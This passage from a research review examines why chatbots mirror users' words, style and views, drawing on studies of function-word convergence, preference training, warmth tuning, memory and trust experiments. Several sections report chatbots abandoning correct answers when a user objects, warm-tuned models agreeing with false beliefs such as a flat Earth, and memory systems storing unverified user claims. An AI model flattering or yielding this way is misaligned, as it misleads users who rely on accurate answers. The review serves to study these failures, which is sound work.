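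Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the DailyDialog replies to see how much grammar they shared with the previous turn. A program broke each sentence into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and Eberstadt counted how many of the rules in one turn reappeared in the next. All eight tuned models reused more rules than the people they replaced, and more than the same models did before tuning. The largest increase was in a small Llama model, which reused 16% of the rules before tuning and 26% after it.

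But the tuned models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to overlap with any text. Even with turns from unrelated conversations, they shared more rules than the raw models' replies did. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same amount of structure, the tuned models' odds of reusing a given rule were about 40% lower than the raw models'. The tuned models' lead over people shrank in four cases, disappeared in three and grew in one. The raw models' odds in this comparison were about twice those of the people they had replaced.

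This is the best available test of whether the excess is real, and much of the excess in tuned models' grammar is not. Some of the remaining overlap may also come from topic, as Eberstadt acknowledges, because some constructions are more common with certain topics. If reply length matters this much when replies stop at 40 tokens, it probably matters more in ordinary chats, where replies are many times longer.

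### Low scores on style matching

Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using LSM. They scored about 29,000 English conversations from WildChat and another 23,000 from a collection covering 25 models. Average scores in the second collection ranged from 63% for an early Llama model to 72% for Claude 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both averaged about 68% in WildChat. Conversations between people usually score between 83% and 94%, according to a tutorial for the word-counting program the researchers used.

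But the same tutorial gives a range of 75% to 88% for texts that aren't conversations. Chatbots' lower scores are more likely to come from users and chatbots writing different kinds of text than from poor mirroring. For example, a user might paste in an error message and get a tutorial back, or type one line and get a cover letter. When Durandard and colleagues had a range of models continue excerpts from novels, where the reply should be the same kind of text as the prompt, the scores rose to around 80%.

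Short messages lower the score further. If a user writes one negation in a 20-word message (5%) and the chatbot writes two in a 200-word reply (1%), the LSM for negations is only 0.33. Durandard and colleagues note that rarer word classes are especially sensitive to such small differences. Negations had the lowest scores in their data but the highest of any function words in Blevins's. A chatbot can be more likely to say "not" after a user does and still use the word at a very different rate, so both results can be true of the same chatbot.

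*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a much larger analysis known from a conference abstract, found a similar split in 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. Users and the AI converged in meaning in about 77% of cases but diverged in linguistic style in about 57%, and the AI did more of the adapting. This is roughly what one would expect from chatbots that stick to the user's subject and write about it in their own way.

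When Durandard and colleagues explained the LSM formula to a Llama model and asked it to score as high as possible, its average score rose from 64% to 67%. Directly adjusting the model's word choices as it wrote raised the average to 71%. A company could therefore get somewhat closer style matching without retraining its model.

### Changes over the course of a conversation

Mirroring mostly does not increase over the course of recorded conversations, though it should if chatbots gradually tuned themselves to their users. Blevins found no consistent trend over as many as ten exchanges. In Chinese, convergence on nouns fell over time.

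Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied a newer model in more detail in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, using 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges. For every reply, they measured how similar its function words were to those in the user's message and to those in a message from a randomly chosen other conversation. The difference is the similarity specific to that conversation. They did the same for the users' side.

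GPT-4o's replies were closer to its own user's messages than to a stranger's by .068 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users were closer to their own chatbot's replies by .037. (Blevins also reports .068, but on a scale that measures something different.) The gap was widest in GPT-4o's first reply, at .171, and then stayed level for the next ten. Durandard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in WildChat, where LSM fell from the first exchange to the second and then showed no further trend. The chatbots seem to respond to each message as it comes, without becoming more attuned to the user over the conversation. The opening message may give them more to match than a follow-up such as "make it shorter".

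A random partner usually differs in topic as well as style, so topic inflates these figures too. Chen and colleagues found that the similarity was concentrated in articles and prepositions, which they associate with subject matter. On the users' side, the similarity was about three times as large in conversations about coding as in chats that fitted none of the study's topic categories.

Chen and colleagues also compared the chats with 500 recorded telephone calls between strangers. Surprisingly, people's function words in the calls were less similar to their partner's than to a random speaker's, perhaps because one person tells a story while the other mostly says things like "uh-huh". The calls consist of short spoken turns and the chats contain long written ones, so Chen and colleagues sensibly don't conclude from this result that almost any positive score is over-convergence.

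Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, analysed chats between 1,500 people from 75 countries and a variety of models, and found that the two sides' wording converged over time in 58 of 98 word categories. However, they counted a category as converging if its trend was above the average trend. Some categories will be above average whether similarity is rising, falling or steady, so the count is very weak evidence of growing similarity. Their test of whether one side's past wording helps to predict the other's next turn is more informative. Depending on the cultural group, users' wording helped to predict the model's in 47% to 81% of categories, and the model's helped to predict the users' in 18% to 46%.

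Chatbots respond more to users than users do to chatbots, across several measures and models. Part of this difference comes from their roles, because a chatbot has to answer the message it receives, while a user is free to change the subject. The finding is less certain for the newest chatbots, since the models in these records range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and companies have changed their models and training since then.

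### Personality and mood

Word counts can miss changes of tone. Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, tried to capture these changes with a standard 50-item personality questionnaire. Seven models each played a chatbot in a service role, such as handling a complaint, while GPT-4o mini played a user with an assigned personality, such as "chronically cynical". Each model had 1,000 conversations, with ten turns per side, and filled in the questionnaire before and after each one.

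The chatbot's answers tended to shift towards the user's personality. The correlation between the user's trait and the shift in the chatbot's was about .38 for agreeableness and .34 for conscientiousness. Most of the shift came within the first few exchanges, which fits the pattern for function words. Telling the chatbot not to take on the user's personality made no significant difference. The chatbot also responded to one trait in a way that wasn't copying. The less emotionally stable the user was, the more agreeable the chatbot became (a correlation of −.30).

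Xing and colleagues admit that these simulated users were caricatures, so they also examined 600 real conversations from WildChat. They had GPT-4o mini answer the questionnaire as if it had been the chatbot in each conversation. The real users had never taken a personality test, so the researchers also had GPT-4o mini estimate their traits from the same transcripts. The two sets of scores were again correlated, most clearly for extraversion (.38). This is weak evidence, because one model produced both sets of scores from the same text, and a lively transcript could easily raise both extraversion scores. The simulations are more convincing, but they show a change in how models answer a questionnaire, and nobody checked whether human readers would notice a change of personality.

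### Whether users converge on chatbots

If chatbots influence their users, the users might also start to write like them. In Blevins's English data, users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converge on each other. Their score of .035 on function words is within the human range of .020 to .036, and their .141 on nouns is just above the range of .103 to .132. Negations were again the exception, at .081. Length affects these scores too, but in the other direction. ChatGPT's long replies usually contain most function words, which leaves few replies without them for comparison and lowers the users' scores. The comparison with human convergence is therefore rough.

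Chen and colleagues found that users' language slowly became more like GPT-4o's, but only in its pronouns. Over the first ten exchanges, their use of "I" and "you" moved closer to the chatbot's, with small effects of 0.14 and 0.22 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a change in how users present themselves, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. People also said "I" less as the telephone calls went on, apparently because speakers refer to themselves less once a conversation gets going. GPT-4o rarely says "I", so users who follow this ordinary pattern will become more like it without being influenced by it. Similarity also rose in just 50.2% of individual conversations.

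An experiment can settle questions that recorded conversations cannot, because the researcher decides how the chatbot writes. In *Mind the Style*, 312 people asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 for directions to an embassy on a map. Each person was randomly assigned a warm, encouraging version or a terse one. The warm version wrote longer messages and used more positive words, but its users did not. Users' style was also no closer to that of the version they had than to that of the other. Users' word rates were associated with the chatbot's in 15 of 37 word categories. The associations were strongest for work-related words and numbers, which both sides may have needed to discuss the same route, and the association was negative for conjunctions. The chats lasted eight minutes at most and had a narrow purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether people adapt more in long or personal conversations.

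Users also seem to follow their own direction in creative work, where they have more freedom to adapt. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) examines stories that people wrote in alternating turns with GPT-4.1 or Claude. Users' new passages were slightly but significantly closer in meaning to their own previous passages than to the model's. The models' passages did not show this pattern. Claude's passages were darker in mood than GPT-4.1's on average.

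Lexical entrainment requires both partners to settle on the same name for something and keep using it, so repeating a partner's words is not enough. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) tested this with a game in which one player describes something so that the other can pick it out. Over repeated rounds, pairs of people usually settle on short names that they both understand. In the experiment, pairs of people and pairs of models formed these conventions, but mixed pairs did not. A chatbot can therefore repeat many of its user's nouns without the two developing the kind of shared vocabulary that people build together.

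## Why language models echo users, and how this differs from human mirroring

A chatbot's echoing has at least five sources: learning to predict text, further training on example answers, training on people's ratings, stored notes about the user, and instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. These sources affect different kinds of mirroring. Text prediction alone can explain much of the repeated wording and even some deference to users' views, but giving way when a user objects seems to come mostly from later training.

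### Predicting the next word

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next word slightly more probable. One of the best clues is what the author has already written. An author who has used "deck" once will probably use it again, and one who skipped capitals in the first line will probably skip them in the tenth. A model therefore predicts better if it raises the probability of words and habits already in the text, a tendency known as in-context copying. In a chat, that text includes the user's messages.

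Blevins and colleagues favour this explanation for the convergence they measured. They suggest that models learn to keep a text consistent because they train on complete documents, many by a single author. This explanation fits their finding that models trained only on prediction echoed the most. The ChatGPT records can't be used to test it, because ChatGPT had been through every stage of training before anyone talked to it.

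Models copy grammar as well as words. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT and another chatbot, Vicuna, completed unfinished sentences. Like the people who described the cowboy and the robber, they tended to reuse the construction from the previous sentence, especially when the verb was the same. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found that, in models as in people, a surprising construction influences the next sentence more than an expected one does. It treats this priming as a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it without any lasting change to the model.

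Prediction also produces some deference to users' views. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much it changed the probability of B. Even "One of the listed options is B", which gives no opinion on the answer, made B more probable in every model. It had at least half the effect of a specialist professor's endorsement, which suggests that much of what looks like deference is priming.

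Mention alone doesn't explain all of the echoing, though. In the models trained only on prediction, a professor's opinion or the user's own raised the odds of B by a further factor of nearly three, while the opinion of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had little more effect than a bare mention. Presumably the models learned this from human writing, where professors tend to be right more often than strangers known to be unreliable, so developers need not have intended it.

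### Training on example answers

Instruction tuning seems to discourage some kinds of repetition and encourage others. Example answers usually add information, which would explain why tuned models reuse less of the previous turn's wording overall. But good answers also tend to name the subject of the request, such as two cities a user wants to compare. This may be why tuned models repeated more proper nouns than people did in a study by Blevins and colleagues, although the study did not test which feature of the examples was responsible.

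Comparing the same model before and after tuning distinguishes echoing caused by tuning from echoing caused by prediction. Developers intend the model to give helpful answers, which can include restating the request. A higher score on measures of how closely the model's wording matches the user's is a by-product.

### Training on people's ratings

In preference training, raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If raters like being agreed with, the chatbot will learn to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts some evidence that they do, from an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences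 sometimes made answers less truthful in order to agree with the user.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when this happens. Agreement increases if, among the answers the model already gives, agreeing goes with a higher predicted rating. For answers that either agree or don't, the effect of a small amount of training is roughly

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score when agreeing − average score when not)

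where p is the share of answers that agree beforehand and β is how strongly training favours high scores. If p is 0.4, β is 0.2 and agreeing answers score half a point higher on average, agreement rises from 40% to about 42.4%. So raters need not prefer agreement every time, since a difference on average is enough. The formula also shows that training has nothing to amplify if the model never agrees to begin with, but the models that Yao and colleagues tested already leaned towards users' claims.

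Chatbots learn to give in to objections during post-training (everything after the prediction stage), but the stage responsible depends on how the developer trains the model. It isn't always preference training, the usual explanation for sycophancy. Yao and colleagues let each of those models answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models trained only on prediction mostly kept their correct answers. The finished chat models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In one family of models, this behaviour was worst after training on examples, and preference training reduced it. In another, it grew at every stage.

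Counting only how often a model changes its answer can hide how strongly a user's claim sways it. The answer changes when the push from the claim exceeds the lead of the model's own answer. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggestion 10%, the lead is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, and a push of 1.5 will not change the answer. If the probabilities were 50% and 30%, the lead would be only about 0.5, and the same push would be enough. Post-training typically made the lead two to twenty times larger, so the finished models changed their answers less often when a claim came with the question, even though the claim swayed them no less.

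These were mostly small open models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the percentages may not apply to today's leading chatbots. The order in which the behaviours appeared is probably more informative.

Preference training seems to matter less for style. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models talk to each other in roles such as school principal and teacher, and measured how much each speaker adopted the other's function words. Models with and without preference training did not differ significantly.

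Developers intend some of what this training produces. They ask for warmth, though they may not ask for agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that OpenAI wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants a "warm relationship" with users. Developers can also get more than they wanted, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

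### What warmth training does to accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training chatbots to sound warmer also makes them agree with users more. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Because the models learned from examples, the experiment can show what accompanies warmth but not whether raters reward it.

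The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, and the warm models' were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down wrote that they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model expressed sympathy and agreed that it was.

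The training may have directly taught some of this agreement. The researchers defined warm language to include validating language as well as empathy and an informal tone, so a model that learned it was partly learning to validate. The extra mistakes on questions that contained no user belief to validate are harder to explain this way.

Training of any kind can make a model worse, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 lower. This suggests that the warm models made more errors because of the warmth rather than the training itself.

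Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They trained three small models on two versions of a larger set of similar conversations. One version kept the original tone of the replies, and the other made them warmer. Training on the original tone hurt accuracy at least as much as training on the warmer one. A Llama model's score on a mathematics test fell from 39% to 25% with the original tone but rose to 41% with the warmer one, and its score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with both. They blame the mismatch between the rambling conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

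This is a serious objection, but it does not show that warmth is harmless. Before the extra training, the three models resisted the user's opinion in only about 4% to 6% of cases on the sycophancy test, so their scores had little room to fall. Shi and colleagues also built a second training set that suited the tests better. Uniform warmth then reduced accuracy only slightly on most tests, but it lowered all three models' scores for sticking to their beliefs under pressure by 9 to 23 points. Models trained to vary their tone with the task did better on this measure in every case.

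Model size may explain part of the disagreement. The cold-training control used larger models, while Shi and colleagues used small ones, which are probably easier to damage. In the earlier study, too, only the smallest model lost general knowledge after warmth training. Training the larger models on replies in their original tone would be a good way to resolve the disagreement.

The harm from training a model to be warm may also depend on what kind of user receives the warm replies in the training data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training can make it easier to talk a model into producing harmful output, although Ibrahim and colleagues saw no such change on their test of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users in the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming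 replies. Such examples at least show that a reply can be warm without agreeing with the user.

### Memory and user profiles

In-context copying normally draws only on the current conversation, but memory systems remove that limit. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how these systems extract short notes from a conversation, retrieve the relevant ones when the same user returns, and format them for the model. If the office worker who called her workplace a circus comes back a month later with a general question about careers, the model may receive a note that she hates her job. Her earlier mood can then affect the answer even if she doesn't mention it.

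These notes can describe the person as well as the facts. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used a prompt that instructed a model to keep a profile of the user's "key personality information" in no more than 20 sentences and update it from each dialogue.

*PersistBench* (2026) isolates the effect of memory by pairing objective questions with stored notes that contain false or extreme beliefs. Models repeated the slant of the notes even though nobody was pressing them to agree, and they sometimes deferred to expertise that the notes attributed to the user. The researchers chose strong beliefs to provoke this behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens with ordinary users.

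A chatbot's agreement with a user can also carry over into later chats. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's claim and save it to the user's profile. A later chat then relies on the claim without access to the original conversation, and the profile may not show that the claim was only something the user said. Companies build memory mostly so that people don't have to repeat themselves, and they are hardly aiming for this kind of echo.

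### Instructions from developers and operators

A company can also instruct a model to mirror users, most easily through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A more elaborate product could measure the user's sentence length, punctuation and use of function words, turn the results into instructions, and update them after every message. Of the five sources, this is the only one in which somebody must have intended the mirroring itself.

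Researchers who change only the system prompt get surprisingly little control over how closely a model matches a user's style. Vijjini and colleagues explained language coordination to models and asked for a high degree of it, a low degree or none. On their 0-to-8 scale, GPT-5 averaged about 4.1 with no instruction and 4.9 when told not to coordinate at all. A small Llama model scored lower when asked for a high degree than when asked for nothing. Concrete instructions about punctuation or sentence length would probably work better than a definition from linguistics, and adjusting a model's word choices directly has already produced somewhat closer style matching.

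System prompts can reduce sycophancy, at least in current models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They were often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt, and a prompt to prioritise accuracy reduced this in all eight. But seven of them also became more likely to deny users validation they deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe. Prompts did much less in older and smaller models. With the best of the eight prompts that Shi and colleagues tried, GPT-4o mini still sided with the user 89% of the time.

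An operator who asks for warmth can therefore also make a model less accurate, probably without intending to. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into a system prompt instead of training on them, accuracy also tended to fall, though less consistently. In one model, it fell by as much as 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

### How human mirroring differs

People mirror one another partly to win approval or to be understood, and partly through priming, which requires no motive. Only priming has a close counterpart in a language model. Blevins and colleagues stress that models have no human-like social or communicative goals when they produce text. Preference training comes closer to approval-seeking because it reinforces the kinds of replies that raters approved of during training, and the chatbot's current behaviour is a result of that past approval. During a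 conversation, a user's pleasure at a reply usually affects the model only through what she types next.

Humans and language models also differ in the effort that echoing takes. Wu and Cai model a speaker as weighing how likely the partner is to recover the message from the words against the effort of producing them. They use this to explain why people align more with a child or a non-native speaker, who may need the help. In one experiment they review, a partner kept describing people by their appearance, calling a doctor "the white coat". Participants then did the same, describing a lawyer as "wearing a tie", and did so more if they believed the partner was a child or a non-native speaker. They adjusted less when a staged technical failure kept the partner from hearing them, so they were adjusting partly to help the partner. A model needs no more work to produce the user's word than any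 other, and its reply would be the same if nobody were going to read it.

Echoing is less informative when it comes from a chatbot. If a busy colleague adopts someone's clumsy name for a project, it suggests she was listening and wanted to make things easier, whereas a chatbot's use of the same name shows that the name was in the text.

Human mirroring also has limits that chatbots mostly lack. People have habits of their own, get tired, and deliberately speak less like a partner they dislike, as the Welsh learners did when the interviewer insulted their language. A chatbot can echo a user as readily in the thousandth message as in the first, and can do so with millions of users at once. But it also has a default style, which is one reason its function words can differ so much from its users'.

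When people talk to each other, both usually adjust. In the recorded chats, the chatbots did most of the adjusting, partly because their role is to answer. In the naming game, mixed pairs of people and models never settled on shared names.

Status affects human mirroring too, since people with less power tend to adapt more to people with more power. They also say "I" more and "we" less. Vijjini and colleagues tested six models for these patterns in 14 pairs of roles, such as justice and lawyer or head chef and sous chef. Four models reproduced the pronoun pattern, most clearly the GPT models. In the lower-status role, words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.3% of GPT-4.1's words, compared with 1.7% in the higher-status role, while "we" and "our" made up 2.9%, compared with 3.7%. The other two models used pronouns almost identically in both roles.

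To measure coordination, the study first paired speakers in the same role, principal with principal and teacher with teacher, to find each role's usual rate for each of eight classes of function word. A speaker coordinated on a class if their rate in the mixed conversation was closer to the partner's usual rate than to their own. In the four open models, both speakers coordinated on about six or seven of the eight classes. The lower-status speaker coordinated slightly more, but the difference was not significant. The models therefore adapted to each other, but without the effect of status seen in humans.

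However, that score is hard to interpret. Suppose personal pronouns normally make up 1% of a principal's words and 4% of a teacher's. Both count as coordinating only if the principal ends up above 2.5% and the teacher below it. If they instead converge on the same rate, usually only one of them counts as coordinating, which gives an average score of four out of eight. The GPT models scored about four. Vijjini and colleagues interpret this as weaker coordination, but two speakers who had become exactly alike would also score about four. The pronoun result is easier to interpret, although it also comes from models playing roles. It shows that the models have learned how bosses and subordinates talk, but not whether a chatbot adapts more to a user who sounds important.

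Models respond to who is speaking when the text makes it clear. The models that Yao and colleagues tested gave more weight to professors than to unreliable strangers, but they were generally swayed more by a user who insisted on an answer than by a professor who merely stated one. A person might well give more weight to the professor, because insisting on an answer doesn't show expertise.

For view mirroring, the most important difference may be that a person is more likely to disagree. A friend's agreement is worth something because she might have disagreed. When users replied to a correct answer with "I think the answer is" and a wrong option, the finished chat models in the same study changed their answers on 61% to 100% of the questions. Some changed nearly all the answers they had held most firmly, but Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so this behavior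 isn't inevitable. Still, a user can't tell from a single reply which kind of model she is talking to, or whether it would have agreed just as readily with the opposite view.

### Whether the missing motive matters

Blevins and colleagues think that models converge for different reasons than people do, but they argue that how users interpret the convergence matters more. They expect human-like convergence to lead users to trust models more, including models that are unreliable for the task.

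There is a good case for this view. A user sees the reply, not the training behind it, so if echoed words make her feel understood, they can do so whatever produced them. If the priming account is right, much human mirroring also has no motive, yet people can still respond to it. Bailenson and Yee's students responded even to a virtual agent that only replayed their head movements. Behaviour is also easier to check in a transcript than intention.

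But people also judge mirroring by the motive they attribute to it, so a user who learns where the echo comes from may respond to it differently. The right fix also depends on the cause. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score during preference training, which might make a chatbot less likely to endorse a user's rash decision to resign but would not stop it from copying spellings like "tmrw". Deleting the user's stored profile would remove opinions saved from earlier conversations, but the chatbot would be just as likely to change its answer when the user objects. Whether an unintended echo can count as manipulation is a separate question that depends on whether manipulation requires intent.

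## Experiments on whether mirroring makes people like and trust a chatbot

People feel closer to a chatbot with a personality like their own than to one with the opposite personality, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the similarity. In one experiment, people responded less well to a chatbot that kept adapting its style to them than to one with a steady style. Agreeing with users may backfire if the chatbot also flatters them. Chatbots can also make people feel close to them without mirroring. There is less evidence about trust than about liking, and most of it comes from questionnaires filled in after one short chat.

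### Matching the user's personality

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with about 100 participants each. Every participant chatted with two versions of a GPT-4 model and knew that both were software. They then rated each version on six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that they understood me". The average of the six ratings was the version's affiliation score, on a scale from −2 to 2.

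The third experiment tested mirroring most directly. Participants filled in a questionnaire that measures five personality traits, including agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The researchers then gave one version of the chatbot the participant's scores as its personality, and gave the other the same scores with the signs reversed. For example, someone who scored 1.5 on agreeableness and −1 on neuroticism would talk to one chatbot that was friendly and calm like them, and another that was disagreeable and anxious. Participants felt closer to the version that mirrored them, with a medium-sized effect (d = 0.57), and 64% preferred it. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance.

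The two versions also differed in tone, which makes the result hard to attribute to mirroring. Most people describe themselves fairly favourably, so reversing their answers tends to produce a less pleasant personality. The mirroring version sent many more positive messages than its opposite (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (d = 0.74), so participants may have preferred it because it was more pleasant. A chatbot can benefit from being pleasant without resembling the user. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot when it was warmer, and also when it was more competent.

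Other results from the third experiment fit both explanations. Agreeable and extroverted participants had the strongest preference for the mirroring version, but the opposite version they saw was disagreeable and withdrawn. The preference was also larger when the two versions' personalities were further apart, as Castiello and colleagues had predicted. But since one personality is the other with the signs reversed, this distance only measures how extreme the participant's answers were. Someone with extreme and mostly favourable answers would get a very pleasant mirroring version and a very unpleasant opposite.

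The first two experiments separate similarity from tone better, because all participants met the same two personalities. In the first, one version of GPT-4 imitated an anxious person and the other a calm one. The more anxious participants were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30), although it was much gloomier. Tone alone can't explain that correlation, but it mattered a great deal overall. The calm version's average affiliation score was 0.61, compared with about −0.2 for the anxious one.

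In the second experiment, extroverts felt closer to an extroverted version of the chatbot, but introverts did not feel closer to an introverted one. Participants as a whole did not like the extroverted version significantly better, even though it was far more cheerful. A cheerful tone is therefore not always enough to make people like a chatbot more, and similarity probably accounts for some of the effect in the third experiment.

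It is also unclear what the mirroring chatbot should be compared with. People don't normally talk to a chatbot designed to be their opposite, and participants might have felt just as close to an ordinary assistant. The chameleon experiments have the same problem, because the accomplices who avoided copying may have seemed unnaturally stiff.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) did use an ordinary chatbot for comparison, though they tested a different kind of tailoring. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, another's had summaries of the earlier chats, and the third's had neither. Participants clearly noticed the tailoring, but their average closeness to the chatbot was 4.22 with the profile, 4.18 with the summaries and 4.16 with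 neither, and these differences were not significant. Tailoring also made no significant difference to how competent, friendly or creepy they found the chatbot.

With over 300 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a fairly small benefit. The result is compatible with the personality experiment, because a chatbot can have information that a user is shy without acting shy itself. But it suggests that an effect measured against a chatbot with the opposite personality may largely disappear when the comparison is with a normal chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which access to past chats didn't make a chatbot more appealing, but made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

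The personality experiments are also limited because they tested the effect of giving a chatbot a personality similar to the user's, rather than the effect of echoing the user's words. The researchers set each chatbot's personality before the conversation started. In the first two experiments, they also limited the chatbot's memory to the last eight turns so that it would not drift towards the participant's language. Personality affects how people write, so the mirroring chatbot may still have sounded like its user, but the researchers did not measure this.

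The affiliation score also partly measures similarity, since two of its six statements are about whether the chatbot seemed similar to or different from the participant. This is probably a minor problem, because the score correlated at 0.89 with an established measure of connection in conversations. None of the statements were about trust. OneReach.ai, whose platform ran the chatbots, funded two of the researchers, and a third is a scientific adviser to the company.

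### Adapting style at every turn

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested something much closer to ordinary mirroring. In their experiment, 162 Americans chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. For half, the chatbot had a single instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. For the others, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into a new instruction, such as to be more casual and sociable. Participants did not know which version they had.

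The researchers expected participants to prefer the adaptive version, but participants were less satisfied with it than with the steady version (d = 0.35) and found it less personal and less human-like. They also rated it less adaptive, at 3.74 out of 5 compared with 4.14 for the steady version. Rapport (p = 0.093) and trust (p = 0.056) did not differ significantly between the two.

The satisfaction result is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared the two versions on seven main outcomes and found p-values below 0.05 for three, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for seven comparisons. The difference in perceived adaptiveness, which was a separate check, is more convincing (p = 0.003).

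Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive version lacked a stable persona. If a chatbot is casual in one reply and formal in the next, its user may not realise that it is following her own style and may just find it inconsistent. People generally expect a conversation partner to keep the same personality. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding from accommodation theory that badly judged adjustment can put people off. But the researchers arrived at it by exploring the chat logs afterwards, and they say it still needs a direct test.

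A more serious weakness is that the two versions matched their users' style equally well on average. The steady version's matching declined during the chat, while the adaptive version's held up better. For example, if the steady version's score fell from 0.80 to 0.70 while the adaptive version's stayed at 0.75, both would average 0.75, but the steady version would have matched its users better at the start, when first impressions form. The experiment therefore compared two ways of instructing a chatbot that produced about the same amount of mirroring, rather than comparing more mirroring with less.

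This makes it hard to say what participants disliked. It may have been the shifts in style, as Brandt and Wang think. But a small model might also overdo an instruction to sound casual, or the steady version might have had a better prompt. To test the persona explanation, researchers could compare a chatbot that adapts gradually with one that adapts abruptly, keeping the average amount of matching the same.

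Other evidence on style is slightly more favourable to mirroring. Brandt and Wang cite earlier research in which matching made a conversational agent seem more trustworthy, particularly to people with a considerate and less involved way of talking. Buckley McMahon's debate experiment found a similar but non-significant difference in trust. Together, these results give little reason to expect style matching to raise or lower trust much.

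### Agreeing with the user

Mirroring someone's views is easier to notice than mirroring their pronouns, so users may be more likely to wonder why the chatbot is doing it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) studied how reactions to mirrored views depend on the chatbot's manner. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either adopted that opinion and argued for it, or continued to present both sides. In each group, it complimented some participants with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and kept a neutral, professional tone with the others.

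Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, based on whether its replies felt artificial, insincere or designed to please. The average ratings out of 7 were:

| | Adopted the user's view | Presented both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |

Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less authentic. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the pattern needs replication because, judging by the standard errors, neither effect would be significant on its own.

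Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raises trust when the chatbot is neutral and lowers it when the chatbot pays compliments. Their evidence for an effect on trust is indirect, because they combined the effect of the chatbot's behaviour on perceived authenticity with the association between perceived authenticity and trust. They controlled the chatbot's behaviour, but not how authentic each participant found it. Someone who already trusted the chatbot might have rated it as more authentic, so the association doesn't prove that perceived authenticity caused the trust.

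Participants felt less irritated and less inclined to find fault when the chatbot agreed with them, and this went with seeing it as more reliable and wanting to use it again. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which also went with more trust. A flattering chatbot that agrees with its user could therefore gain trust in these ways while losing some by seeming insincere. The indirect results alone don't show whether trust rises or falls overall.

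Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. It is therefore surprising that the compliments affected how they responded when the chatbot agreed with them. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, so the effect might not come from praise alone.

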